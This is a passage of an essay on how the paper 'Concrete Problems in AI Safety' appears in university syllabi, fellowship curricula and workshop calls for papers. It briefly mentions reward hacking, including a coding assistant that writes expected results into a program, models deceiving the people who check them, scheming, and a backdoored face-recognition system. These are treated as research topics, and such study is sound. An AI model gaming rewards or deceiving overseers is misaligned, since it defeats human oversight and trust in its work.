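A law casebook on regulating AI, published on the Harvard-hosted platform Open Casebook, assigns a larger share of the original text, requiring pages 2 to 21 of the 29-page paper. The reading appears under the heading "Technical Reasons for Lack of Control" in *Threat 1*, a chapter on losing control of AI. The chapter is undated, but its newest readings are from 2023.

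The other five required readings in that part of the chapter include a paper on analysing extreme risks, a magazine article about unexpected abilities in large AI models, and OpenAI's account of the boat race, by Amodei and Jack Clark. The recommended readings include Steven Kerr's management article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", about reward hacking by employees.

One of the chapter's guiding questions calls for examples of reward functions that break, which the paper provides. But a note beside the paper recommends it for a different question, why people might overestimate or underestimate the dangers of AI. Open Casebook thus uses a research agenda as evidence in a debate about how much to worry about AI. In the class exercise that follows, groups identify what makes a loss of control more likely, who could influence it and how to get them to act. The paper helps with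 the first task but contains almost nothing about the other two.

Twenty pages is a lot to ask of this audience. They include the statistics of distributional shift, which the Simon Fraser lecturer did not assign to computing students. A few pages on side effects and reward hacking would have been enough to answer the guiding questions.

In spring 2018, Columbia University's computer science department offered *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, a course largely about policy. It was taught by Chad DeChant and required students to have taken an advanced course in AI or a related subject. DeChant gave "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" its own session on 19 March, titled "Concrete AI Safety". It was the sixteenth meeting, after classes on regulation, unemployment and predictive policing.

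DeChant first assigned fifteen chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* over four meetings, along with two articles by sceptics. His students therefore read the paper as a technical follow-up to Bostrom, while students at Simon Fraser read it as the alternative to him. DeChant's order is closer to Amodei's idea of a thread from the short term to the long term.

Columbia University paired the paper with a 2016 study of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot and a person share the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. The optional readings included a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether agents behave safely. This combination is a better use of the paper than assigning it alone, because a student could read about the problems, a proposed solution and some tests in one week. A guest lecture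 three weeks later, also titled "AI Safety", instead covered mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification.

### Courses devoted to safety

Stanford University's *CS 521* was a seminar of weekly talks run by Dorsa Sadigh in spring 2018. Students taking it for credit had to attend six of the eight talks. The schedule lists no readings, so the paper's absence means little. The seminar did cover some of the paper's ideas. Sadigh mentions "reward misalignment and hacking" in her description, and Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, spoke on 3 May about scalable oversight, the problem of training agents when good feedback is hard to get. Most of the other speakers dealt with self-driving cars, security, formal verification or regulation.

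Later courses provide a better test because their instructors listed readings on the paper's own subjects. Daniel Brown's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* at the University of Utah covers agents that learn from people, and its dates match autumn 2023. Brown assigned two papers for a meeting on faulty rewards. One was on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even from a correct reward. The other was on inverse reward design, in which a robot treats its stated reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is not on his reading list for any meeting.

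For Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), Peter Henderson suggested 18 readings for the week on specifying rewards and another 15 for the week on scalable oversight. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is not among the 33, but at least three of them are later work by its authors, two by Christiano and one by Steinhardt with colleagues.

The format of Princeton University's course may have counted against the paper. Students reviewed research by arguing for or against it, the critics had to name missing experiments, and the audience scored the work before and after the debate. A paper that reports no experiments gives students less to argue about. But Henderson also listed research agendas and surveys, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

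Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025), taught by Boaz Barak, had a week on scheming, reward hacking and deception. The resources for that week include a 2024 survey of reward hacking by Lilian Weng but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). The paper wasn't in the opening week's reading either, according to Jay, Natalia and Atticus, three students who wrote up the class. The class read an argument that AI is a "normal technology", a study of how long a task AI systems can complete, and the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress. Before the first lecture, students also replicated an experiment in which narrow training on bad examples made language models broadly misaligned. That experiment used current models, whereas the paper's proposed projects start with toy worlds and Atari games.

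Barak's first lecture still covered some of the same problems. Jay and colleagues report that he went through the field's worries roughly in order from "classic to sci-fi". Failure in unfamiliar conditions and reward hacking came towards the classic end, followed by the problem of supervising AI on tasks too complex for people to check. His example of reward hacking was a coding assistant that writes the expected results directly into a program instead of computing them. The students added that they didn't mean "sci-fi" as an insult, since many things once regarded as science fiction are now real, whereas the Simon Fraser lecturer had used the same label to set a topic aside.

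University of Utah and Princeton University both list the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning study, which also dates from 2016 and which DeChant had taught alongside "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so age alone does not explain why these instructors passed over the latter. Both also list another research agenda, a 2018 paper by Leike and others on learning rewards from people, which Brown made the reading for his first class on alignment. Each of these works has an advantage over "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in a specialist course. The 2016 study offers a method that students can analyse, and Leike's agenda is newer and more focused on one approach.

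Other instructors used the paper's terms, whether or not they assigned the paper. In autumn 2024, Stanford University (2024) ended another course, CS 120, with a lecture called "Scalable Oversight: How to Supervise Advanced AI?", and Stanford University (2025) covered the topic again a year later. In spring 2026, UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) had a class on reward hacking in the third week and one on scalable oversight just before the final presentations. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists scalable oversight in a syllabus that begins with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Although these headings don't show what students read, they do show that scalable oversight, one of the two topics the Simon Fraser lecturer skipped, has become a standard part of the subject.

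The newest course in the sample, Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, is for mathematicians and is planned for 2026–27. It suggests a textbook by Dan Hendrycks and the curriculum of the Iliad Intensive, a training programme, and links to lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. The early lists had to rely on individual papers, but an instructor can now start from a textbook or another university's course.

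The table lists the courses by date, with the two undated ones last. "Not established" means the available course information gives topics but does not show whether students had to read the paper.

| Course | Year | Role of the paper | Taught beside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University, AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy | Spring 2018 | Core reading later on | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
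| Stanford University, CS 521 | Spring 2018 | Not named; no readings set | Talks on vehicles, security, verification and learned rewards |
| Carnegie Mellon, *Machine Learning in Production* | Autumn 2022 | Mentioned but not assigned | Safety measures for self-driving vehicles |
| University of Utah, CS 6960 | Autumn 2023 | Absent | Reward modelling, goal misgeneralisation, inverse reward design |
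| University of Toronto, CSC2547 | Winter 2024 | Not established | Idealised agents, then safety methods for language models |
| Stanford University, CS 120 | Autumn 2024 and 2025 | Not established | Human preferences, interpretability, scalable oversight |
| Princeton University, COS 598A | Spring 2025 | Absent from the weeks on rewards and oversight | Later work on reward specification and human feedback |
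| Harvard University, CS 2881R | Autumn 2025 | Absent from the opening and reward hacking weeks | Weng's survey, work on scheming and deception |
| UMass Amherst, CS 690S | Spring 2026 | Not established | Learning from demonstrations and human feedback |
| IIT Kharagpur, safety of language models | Spring 2026 | Not established | Jailbreaks, model editing, unlearning |
| Fields Academy, Mathematics for AI Safety | 2026–27 | Absent from the suggested readings | Hendrycks's textbook, the Iliad curriculum |
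| Simon Fraser University, CMPT 310 | Undated | Optional reading, but the basis of a lecture | Nothing else; the lecture follows the paper |
| Open Casebook, chapter on control | Undated, 2023 or later | Core reading, pages 2 to 21 | The boat race, extreme risks, emergent abilities |

None of the thirteen courses is known to have used the paper as a first reading. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seems to feature most prominently in courses that also cover subjects other than safety, but the pattern is weak. With so few courses, four of them unresolved, a handful of new syllabi could change it.

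### Why dedicated courses came late

The Toronto course in the table ran in winter 2024 (University of Toronto, 2024) as CSC2547, taught by the machine learning researcher Roger Grosse (University of Toronto, *Past Courses*). To the best of Grosse's knowledge, it was only the fifth time that anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university. He thought that all but one of the others had started within the previous six months.

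Some of the evidence supports Grosse. Elad Hazan's *Teaching* page lists an advanced seminar at Princeton called "AI Safety & Alignment" for autumn 2023, just inside Grosse's six months. Harvard's first course on the subject came later, in 2025, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant for Barak's class.

But Grosse's account leaves out some earlier teaching. The University of Utah's *Course Syllabus* (2022) shows that Brown was already teaching human-AI alignment in autumn 2022, a year before the schedule in the table. Wise's *EA syllabi and teaching materials* (2018) lists the Berkeley course "Safety and control for artificial general intelligence", which Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught in autumn 2018.

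Berkeley's course, two years of Utah's and Hazan's seminar make four, so Toronto's would indeed be the fifth. The match must be partly luck, because Grosse believed that nearly all the earlier courses were new in the six months before his, and of these four only Hazan's seminar was. He must have been counting some other courses and missing some of these, so the true total was probably higher than five. It would be higher still if DeChant's course and Sadigh's seminar count, although Grosse could fairly have excluded both, since one was mostly about policy and the other was a series of talks.

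Courses were easy to miss. Julia Wise collects syllabi on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on related subjects. Her list has dozens of entries, some added in 2025, but it includes only two university courses devoted to AI safety, Berkeley's and Harvard's. It omits Utah's, Toronto's and both of Princeton's.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, described a similar gap when it launched its own course in 2022. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* says that no earlier course had aimed to introduce students to empirical safety research, and that none had the lectures, readings and assignments of an ordinary university course. The Center was promoting its own course, and the second claim is too strong if it covers courses like DeChant's, which had readings, papers and an exam. The first claim is more plausible, since neither of the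 2018 courses in the table trained students to run safety experiments.

Grosse's number was therefore probably too low, but he was right that regular courses were rare. For most of the paper's first seven years, few universities had a dedicated course that could have assigned it. A student was more likely to come across it in a single lecture or seminar, though the direct evidence is thin, mainly DeChant's one session and the Carnegie Mellon slides. Nobody knows when the Simon Fraser lecturer wrote the notes, so they may not be from those years.

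Instructors had many more texts to choose from by the time dedicated courses multiplied. Grosse complained that the field had developed mostly outside universities and that its basic ideas were scattered across the internet, so he wanted to use conference-style research papers where he could. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have been one of the few such papers available in 2017, but in 2025 Barak could fill his second week's required reading with only papers on language models from 2022 or later.

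Timing may not be the only reason. Barak required students to be comfortable with proofs and able to train a basic neural network. Such students have less need for the paper's example of a robot knocking over a vase to understand how an objective can go wrong, so a specialist course might have moved past the paper quickly even in 2018. Critch and Russell's course would be the best test. Russell's research group had given the paper its highest rating, but Wise's entry for the course does not list the readings.

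## Where does it stand in fellowship and self-study curricula?

Before university courses on AI safety became common, people who wanted to study it in a group mostly had to do so outside their degrees. Many joined AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course that Effective Altruism Cambridge started in 2021. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed the curriculum. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of the Cambridge group, took over the course in 2022 and still runs a successor.

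There is no sign that any version of that course made "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" a core reading. The Center for AI Safety's course, Introduction to ML Safety, included the paper only as optional reading, beside a newer agenda that two of the paper's authors helped write.

### A course that began with AGI

One round of AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The organisers sorted participants into groups of four to six by how much they already knew, and each group met its facilitator for 90 minutes a week. A core reading therefore reached about 150 people at once, who had to discuss it a few days later. A top rating in CHAI's bibliography didn't guarantee that anyone would read or discuss a paper.

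Ngo asked participants to prepare for about two hours a week by doing the core readings and one exercise. He gave roughly the first half of the eight weeks to the reasons for worrying about advanced AI and the second half to technical proposals. Participants then had four weeks for a project. One of his 2022 suggestions for experienced programmers was close to an experiment in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They could take a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and use human feedback to train an agent to do something there that nobody could write a reward formula for.

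Ngo started with general intelligence because he considered it "the key concept underpinning the course". In 2022, the first week's readings included an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, part of Ngo's own introduction to AGI safety, and a forecast of when computers might be powerful enough for AGI. An earlier version of the course began even further from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It is preserved in another group's adaptation, *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, where the first week is called "AGI and superintelligence" and the second opens with Bostrom's "The superintelligent will".

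"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had been easy to assign to sceptics because it left out superintelligence. Ngo's participants had applied for a course on AGI, so for them the omission was a drawback. The paper could hardly have come first in such a course, but it would have fitted into the second week, on how AI systems come to have the wrong goals. Ngo instead assigned a 2020 post by Krakovna and others on "specification gaming", a near-synonym for reward hacking, which he estimated took 15 minutes to read.

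The table shows the readings on reward hacking in successive versions, and what is known of the paper's role in each.

| Version | Opening topic | Reading on reward hacking | Role of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early syllabus, as adapted in *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | AGI and superintelligence | Krakovna's post, optional | Absent |
| January to March 2022 | AGI | Krakovna's post, core | Not core |
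| Late 2022 | AGI | Krakovna's post, core | Absent from core and further readings |
| Early 2023 | AGI | Krakovna's post, core | Not core |
| 2024 | AI and the years ahead | Krakovna's post, optional | Absent from the unit introducing alignment |
| 2026 | The technical challenge with AI | An explainer and an article on current models, both core | Absent from the readings on why safety is hard |

### Which of the five problems survived

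The course taught some of the paper's subjects at length, with one of its seven units on reward misspecification and two on scalable oversight (BlueDot Impact, 2023). BlueDot Impact's *Resources* for the reward misspecification unit defines reward hacking much as Amodei and colleagues did.

Distributional shift came back in a different form. Amodei and colleagues worried most about a system that performs badly in unfamiliar conditions without noticing. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* in 2023 covered goal misgeneralisation, in which the system stays competent in the new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. This can happen even if its designers got the reward right. The five problems have no heading for it, so a teacher who wanted to cover it needed another text.

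Side effects and safe exploration received less coverage. Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, listed the materials for a round of the course that he was helping to teach. The list includes one paper on side effects, by Krakovna and others (2020), in an alternative version of the last week, and nothing on safe exploration.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the term for the problem of supervising a system when a proper check takes too long to repeat often. Reynolds defines it as supervision that stays reliable even after models reach roughly human-level performance. At that point, more time may not help, because the supervisor may be unable to tell good work from bad.

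The methods in the course address this harder version. In iterated amplification, people break a task into pieces small enough to check, train a model on them, and use that model to help with larger pieces. One assigned experiment broke down the task of summarising whole novels. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge its work quickly without reading the book. BlueDot Impact wanted participants to be able to explain the assumptions behind iterated amplification, the evidence for it and its limitations. The course also covers debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

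Much of this material came from Christiano, Olah, Steinhardt and Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Newcomers were reading their later work instead of the paper itself. Ngo assigned about 35 core readings in late 2022, not counting the optional introduction to machine learning. At least twelve were by one or more of the four, and all but one of those twelve were newer than the paper. The pattern continued in 2024, when two of the four core readings in BlueDot Impact's Unit 4, on scalable oversight, were papers that Christiano and Amodei had written with others.

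### BlueDot's current course

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is the current successor to Ngo's course. It is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join a two-hour video call with about eight others and an expert. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across all its courses, including those on strategy and governance. The number who have worked through the technical readings must be smaller, but it is probably still far larger than the combined enrolment of the university courses that have assigned the paper.

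The course starts with why AI is technically hard to make safe. Later units cover training safer models, testing for dangerous abilities, interpretability and limiting the harm a model can do. In the last unit, participants choose a focus and write a one-page plan. No unit is named after any of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

In the part of *Unit 1* on why building AI safely is hard, BlueDot Impact lists six core readings and four optional ones, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is not among them. Participants learn the paper's term "reward hacking" from a core reading called "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking", which is about systems they may have used themselves. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had to illustrate the problem with an imagined robot that switched off its own vision.

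In the 2024 version, BlueDot Impact's Unit 2, which introduced alignment, also omitted the paper from its seven core readings and twenty optional ones. The optional readings included Krakovna's post, several essays on how AI could cause a catastrophe, and two pieces about digital minds, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the omission of a survey of technical problems.

These choices spread well beyond BlueDot's own participants. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was sending people who wanted to organise a course to Ngo's curriculum, including a version that groups could read within a two-hour session. When 80,000 Hours put a notice on Leike's old syllabus in April 2024, the first resource it recommended was the alignment curriculum from AI Safety Fundamentals, as the course was by then called. TAISI, a group in Toronto, ran a fellowship in autumn 2025 and described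 its readings as almost a copy of BlueDot's. Copying saves a volunteer organiser weeks of work, but it can also repeat one curriculum designer's omission in a dozen programmes. Counting those programmes would exaggerate how many people had considered the paper and decided against it.

### A course for empirical researchers

Introduction to ML Safety seemed a better fit for the paper. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spent eight months on the course before its release in 2022. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* praises Ngo's curriculum as the best conceptual overview of the field, but argues that most existing resources assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. The Center wanted to attract machine learning researchers and thought it unwise to assume they had that openness.

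Amodei and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2016. The Center's course is also designed much like the paper. It leaves out research areas that have no experimental side yet, and it mentions existential risks in the opening lecture but doesn't discuss them fully until the last section. Students complete programming assignments on topics such as detecting anomalies and defending models against manipulated inputs.

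The Center tried the course out on students in its ML Safety Scholars summer programme. The syllabus for a later online run covers eight weeks and requires two of four coding assignments. Judging by its readings, it must date from mid-2023 or later. The required reading for the first week is "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the first of two optional readings on AI safety that week, and a longer optional list covers deep learning. The optional reading for week 6 returns to side effects with two newer papers.

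The organisers who shared the aims of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" most closely put it in the first week as optional reading for beginners.

### The successor

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) is the closest thing to a second edition of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini of Google wrote it with Steinhardt and Schulman, two of the six people who wrote the earlier paper. They describe it as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", written with five years of hindsight. Like the earlier paper, it reports no new experiments. Each section explains why a problem matters and then suggests research.

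"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" has four headings. Robustness is about building models that withstand attacks and very unusual events. Monitoring means detecting misuse, judging when to trust a model's output, and finding abilities or flaws that nobody knew it had. Alignment means giving models objectives that reflect human values, which are hard to specify, and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety means using machine learning to make the environment around AI systems safer, for example by finding security flaws in ordinary software or improving the forecasts that political leaders rely on. In an earlier version, from December 2021, this last heading was "External Safety".

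Hendrycks and colleagues say that Robustness and parts of Alignment extend themes from the 2016 paper. They don't match the problems one by one, but comparing the two texts gives roughly this result.

| Problem in 2016 | Closest match in 2021 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Robustness, plus anomaly detection and calibration under Monitoring | More attention to rare disasters and deliberate attacks |
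| Reward hacking | "Proxy gaming" under Alignment | A learned reward needs defending like any other model under attack |
| Side effects | "Unintended consequences" under Alignment | Includes unplanned goals such as seeking power |
| Scalable oversight | No section of its own; parts of Monitoring and Alignment | More concern about models deceiving the people who check them |
| Safe exploration | No section of its own; brief advice on constraints and caution under Alignment | Almost gone |

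Distributional shift was split between Robustness, which covers performing well in a new setting, and Monitoring, which covers recognising poor performance, under the name of calibration. For robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must obey stop signs that are tilted or half hidden but ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. The overconfident speech recognisers of 2016 were poorly calibrated. The 2021 paper also describes "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. Such errors are close to what Ngo's course taught as goal misgeneralisation.

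The treatment of reward hacking changed more. By 2021 designers often trained one neural network to score behaviour and a second to earn high scores from it. This rewards the second network for finding any mistakes in the first, much as an attacker looks for an image that will fool a classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend making the scoring network robust to attack and testing it regularly for loopholes. The 2016 paper had proposed something similar, but as one of many remedies. Students who have done the course's programming assignment on adversarial robustness have already practised a skill that applies to reward hacking.

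The biggest difference is that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on accidents and sets deliberate harm aside, while the 2021 paper covers deliberate harm throughout. In one of the later paper's examples, an attacker tampers with a face-recognition system so that it opens the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The 2021 paper also covers abilities that appear unplanned as models grow, such as the arithmetic GPT-3 picked up without specific training. The 2016 paper gives readers no reason to expect that they would need a method for finding out what a finished model can do.

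In late 2022, Ngo listed "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety," the successor to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," as further reading for the third week, noting its links to mainstream machine learning. He did not list the original in any week.

### Fellowships and student groups in 2026

BlueDot Impact presents its course as preparation for competitive fellowships, including MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, and ARENA, which trains research engineers. The paper's role in those two programmes is not established. It has little obvious relevance to the public *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, whose questions include what participants would need to observe to conclude that AGI is less than ten years, five years or six months away, and how safety research should change if scaling up language models turns out to be enough for AGI. The second week covers whether the world is vulnerable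 to AI, a question the 2016 paper deliberately avoids.

Student groups offer a closer comparison with BlueDot. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) ran an eight-week introductory reading group in summer 2026. According to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), it began with machine learning and then trends in AI progress, before turning to objectives that fail to capture what people want. *Week 2* covers that subject, moving from classic examples of reward hacking to training with human feedback, and its core readings all date from 2020 or later. MAIA assigns no work outside the weekly meetings, so a 29-page paper like "Concrete Problems" is an awkward choice.

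### Why organisers chose other texts

These programmes seem never to have had the paper as a core reading, so its optional status is not a demotion within them, though it had high standing on the lists of 2016 to 2018. There is no explanation in Ngo's weekly notes or the Center's announcement for why it lost that standing, but the organisers gave reasons for some related choices.

Ngo's decision to build the course around AGI explains why the paper was not the first reading. He also had doubts about its central term. In a note for the last week of the 2022 course, he wrote that he didn't usually talk about "accident" risks, because deliberate misbehaviour by an AI is quite different from a standard accident. By the paper's definition, an AI that deceives its makers would still be an accident, since they did not intend it. But Ngo is right that the word brings to mind a knocked-over vase,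 and his participants spent much of their time on systems that mislead people on purpose. He was commenting on a different text, so the note shows how he thought about the subject but is not a stated reason for leaving the paper out.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the clearest reason for preferring something newer: large pretrained models had created problems that nobody had identified in 2016.

The remaining explanations are inferences, and the most obvious is length. From the first week onwards, none of Ngo's core readings in late 2022 took more than 35 minutes by his own estimate, and he often assigned a blog post in place of the research paper it described. He estimated 50 minutes for "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably take at least as long. But he also assigned single sections of long works, so he could have assigned a few pages on side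 effects or reward hacking. Length also doesn't explain why the paper was missing from his further readings, which included a governance agenda that he expected to take two hours.

The paper's reliance on reinforcement learning is a weaker explanation for its decline, at least for the early years, because Krakovna's post was full of game-playing agents and simulated robots, and Ngo's main reading on goal misgeneralisation was a study of deep reinforcement learning. The rise of language models can't have started the decline, because the paper was already missing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Both explanations are stronger now, because BlueDot Impact expects applicants to know the basics of how language models are trained and can show them reward hacking in those same models.

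Competition from newer texts is the explanation that best fits the evidence. A short post explained reward hacking, later papers by the same authors covered scalable oversight, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" offered a more recent list of things to work on. Organisers still want such lists. BlueDot Impact assigns two newer agendas in its current second unit, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" and "Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions". It allows 25 minutes in total for these and a third text, so it is evidently willing to give beginners a small part of a long research agenda.

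## What have workshop calls and citing papers taken from it?

Workshop organisers have used terms from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" far more often than they have credited the paper. "Reward hacking" was a heading in a call for papers within about a year of the paper's release, but none of the ten later calls compared below mentions the paper, and an organiser can use the term without having read it. A smaller number of researchers built on the paper's proposals, most visibly at DeepMind. Thousands of papers cite it, probably most of them in passing.

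Workshops are a good place to look for shared vocabulary. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, so researchers attach workshops to the large AI conferences. The organisers' calls for papers list the topics they want, which gives newcomers a reason to describe their work in the same words.

### Three of the five names, under a different scheme

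*Safe Machine Learning*, the description of a May 2019 workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, lists eleven topics. Reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration are among them by name. Distributional shift is covered under "Adaptation", where the organisers ask how a system can cope when new data barely overlap with its training data. Scalable oversight is missing. The nearest topic, "Monitoring", is about telling whether a large system is performing well, whereas the paper's problem is how to train a system when good feedback is scarce.

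The organisers credit their scheme to a 2018 blog post by Pedro Ortega and others at DeepMind, and do not mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The post divides safety problems into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances) and assurance (watching, understanding and controlling it, before and after it goes into use).

Amodei and colleagues had also sorted problems by where a design goes wrong, and two of their three groups have counterparts in the newer scheme. Reward hacking and side effects fall under specification, and safe exploration and distributional shift fall under robustness. Scalable oversight was its own group in 2016 but has no equivalent in the newer scheme, where assurance is a much broader category. The ICLR organisers put interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility (whether people can still stop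 a system that would get more reward by continuing) under assurance.

This division also reached policy readers. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology, groups AI safety problems into the same three categories in a brief.

In the ICLR entry on side effects, the organisers want a method that works across many tasks and creates no bad incentives of its own, such as a robot's incentive to shut a worker's window to protect its score. Amodei and colleagues had warned about such incentives in 2016, and by 2019 organisers had made avoiding them part of the problem.

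Listing a topic did not guarantee submissions on it. Krakovna (2019), who co-organised the workshop, reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that 14 of the 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples and only five were about long-term safety or value alignment. Her breakdown has no entry for side effects, and none of the five long-term papers she summarises deals with them.

Some of those five bear on other problems from the 2016 list. Ryan Carey altered standard test environments, including a pinball game, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. He found that a "quantilizing" agent, which chooses at random among its better options instead of always taking the best, avoided exploiting the difference. Vanessa Kosoy proposed an algorithm that avoids traps by leaving some decisions to an outside adviser, which is a form of safe exploration. For future work, a panel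 at the workshop suggested what amounts to a side-effects test, in which an agent must build new structures in Minecraft without touching the existing ones.

### Wording older than the paper

Part of the ICLR call dates from before the paper's release. Steinhardt, one of the paper's six authors, helped run a series of workshops called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP* (short for "call for papers"), invited submissions to the first workshop on 5 April 2016, eleven weeks before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. The workshop took place at ICML, another major machine learning conference, two days after the paper's release.

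Under "Adaptation", Steinhardt asked how learning systems can detect and adapt to changes in their environment, such as test data that doesn't overlap with the training data, and how an agent should act in a radically new context. Both questions reappeared in the calls for the next two workshops in the series and, slightly reworded, at ICLR in 2019. The ICLR organisers therefore probably took their version of distributional shift from these calls rather than from the paper. Someone who searched only for the paper's themes would have credited it with wording that Steinhardt, one of its authors, had already published elsewhere.

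The second workshop was at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in December 2016. Steinhardt (2016) added "awareness" and "value learning" to the topics in a second *CfP*. Awareness concerns whether a system can recognise that its predictions are no longer reliable, which is close to what the paper emphasised about distributional shift. The paper had been out for nearly three months, but Steinhardt neither mentioned it nor asked for work on reward hacking or side effects. NIPS's official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, does use the term "distributional shift".

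The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored that workshop. In *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, CSER reports that it featured 29 papers, and explains that such workshops make safety part of the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had much the same aims, but the organisers pursued them under the name of reliability.

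The full call for the 2017 ICML workshop gave reward hacking its own heading, under which Steinhardt and three co-organisers asked how to make a system's objective immune to it. ICML's shorter abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, omits reward hacking and covers robustness, awareness and adaptation. Steinhardt had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so his use of its term a year later is weak evidence that other people had adopted it.

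### Organisers outside the authors' circle

Workshops whose organisers had no part in the paper are better evidence of its influence. The strongest example is AISafety, which has run since 2019 at IJCAI, a large general AI conference, according to IJCAI's *AI Safety*. IJCAI-ECAI's *AISafety 2022* lists 18 topics, four of which contain names from the paper: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift. The entry on side effects begins "Avoiding negative side effects", which is the paper's name for the problem.

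Half of the eight organisers came from universities, and others worked at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and the French research institute CEA LIST. They wanted to bring AI together with safety engineering, which analyses hazards in systems such as aircraft and factories. One worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had promoted the paper in 2016, so the group had some connection to the early enthusiasts. Four of the five names probably came from the paper or something derived from it.

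IJCAI's *AISafety 2024* still listed all four names. The organisers had added a question about generative AI and a topic on complying with regulations, but they had carried over most of the list from 2022, so the names' presence is poor evidence that anyone had gone back to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

The missing problem, safe exploration, appeared in the call for another workshop at the same 2022 conference. In IJCAI's *Safe RL Workshop Topics*, the organisers listed it beside satisfying safety constraints and predicting when an agent will violate them, but named none of the other four problems. Researchers had been studying safe exploration under that name for years before 2016, so its appearance isn't evidence of the paper's influence. "Distributional shift" is an old term too. "Scalable oversight" is a much better sign of influence because it is more distinctive.

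The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* replaced the 2016 paper's vocabulary with that of its 2021 successor, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". They used the successor's four headings, recommended it as background, and wrote "proxy gaming" instead of "reward hacking". They believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risks explicitly, and they set aside $50,000 in prizes for papers that explained how their work related to those risks. Amodei and colleagues had left existential risks out of the 2016 paper to reach the same community.

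Organisers have since gone further in that direction. AAAI (2025), which runs another large AI conference, called for papers for a special track on alignment at its January 2026 meeting. The track is part of the main conference, so it carries more prestige than a workshop. Its eight topics include scalable oversight and superintelligence. The other four problems are not listed by name, though the robustness topic covers systems that have to work in new environments.

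UAI's *2nd Workshop on Safe AI (SafeAI)*, from summer 2026, was about agents that act on their own over long periods. The organisers asked for work on safe exploration and distribution shift, and they listed reward hacking first among the ways that agents fail, followed by goal misgeneralisation and hijacking. The organisers of ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good*, from the same summer, used none of the paper's five problem names. They were interested in subjects such as disinformation, public institutions and cooperation between AI systems.

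The table lists the calls in order. It counts a problem only if the organisers used the paper's name for it or a close variant.

| Workshop or track | Date held | Problems named | How the organisers divided the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, Reliable Machine Learning | June 2016 | None | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| NIPS, Reliable Machine Learning | December 2016 | Distributional shift | The same, plus awareness and value learning |
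| ICML, Reliable Machine Learning | August 2017 | Reward hacking, distributional shift | Seven topics, including human factors |
| ICLR, Safe Machine Learning | May 2019 | Reward hacking, side effects, safe exploration | Specification, robustness, assurance |
| IJCAI, AISafety | July 2022 | All except safe exploration | A list of 18 topics |
| IJCAI, Safe RL | July 2022 | Safe exploration | A short list of topics |
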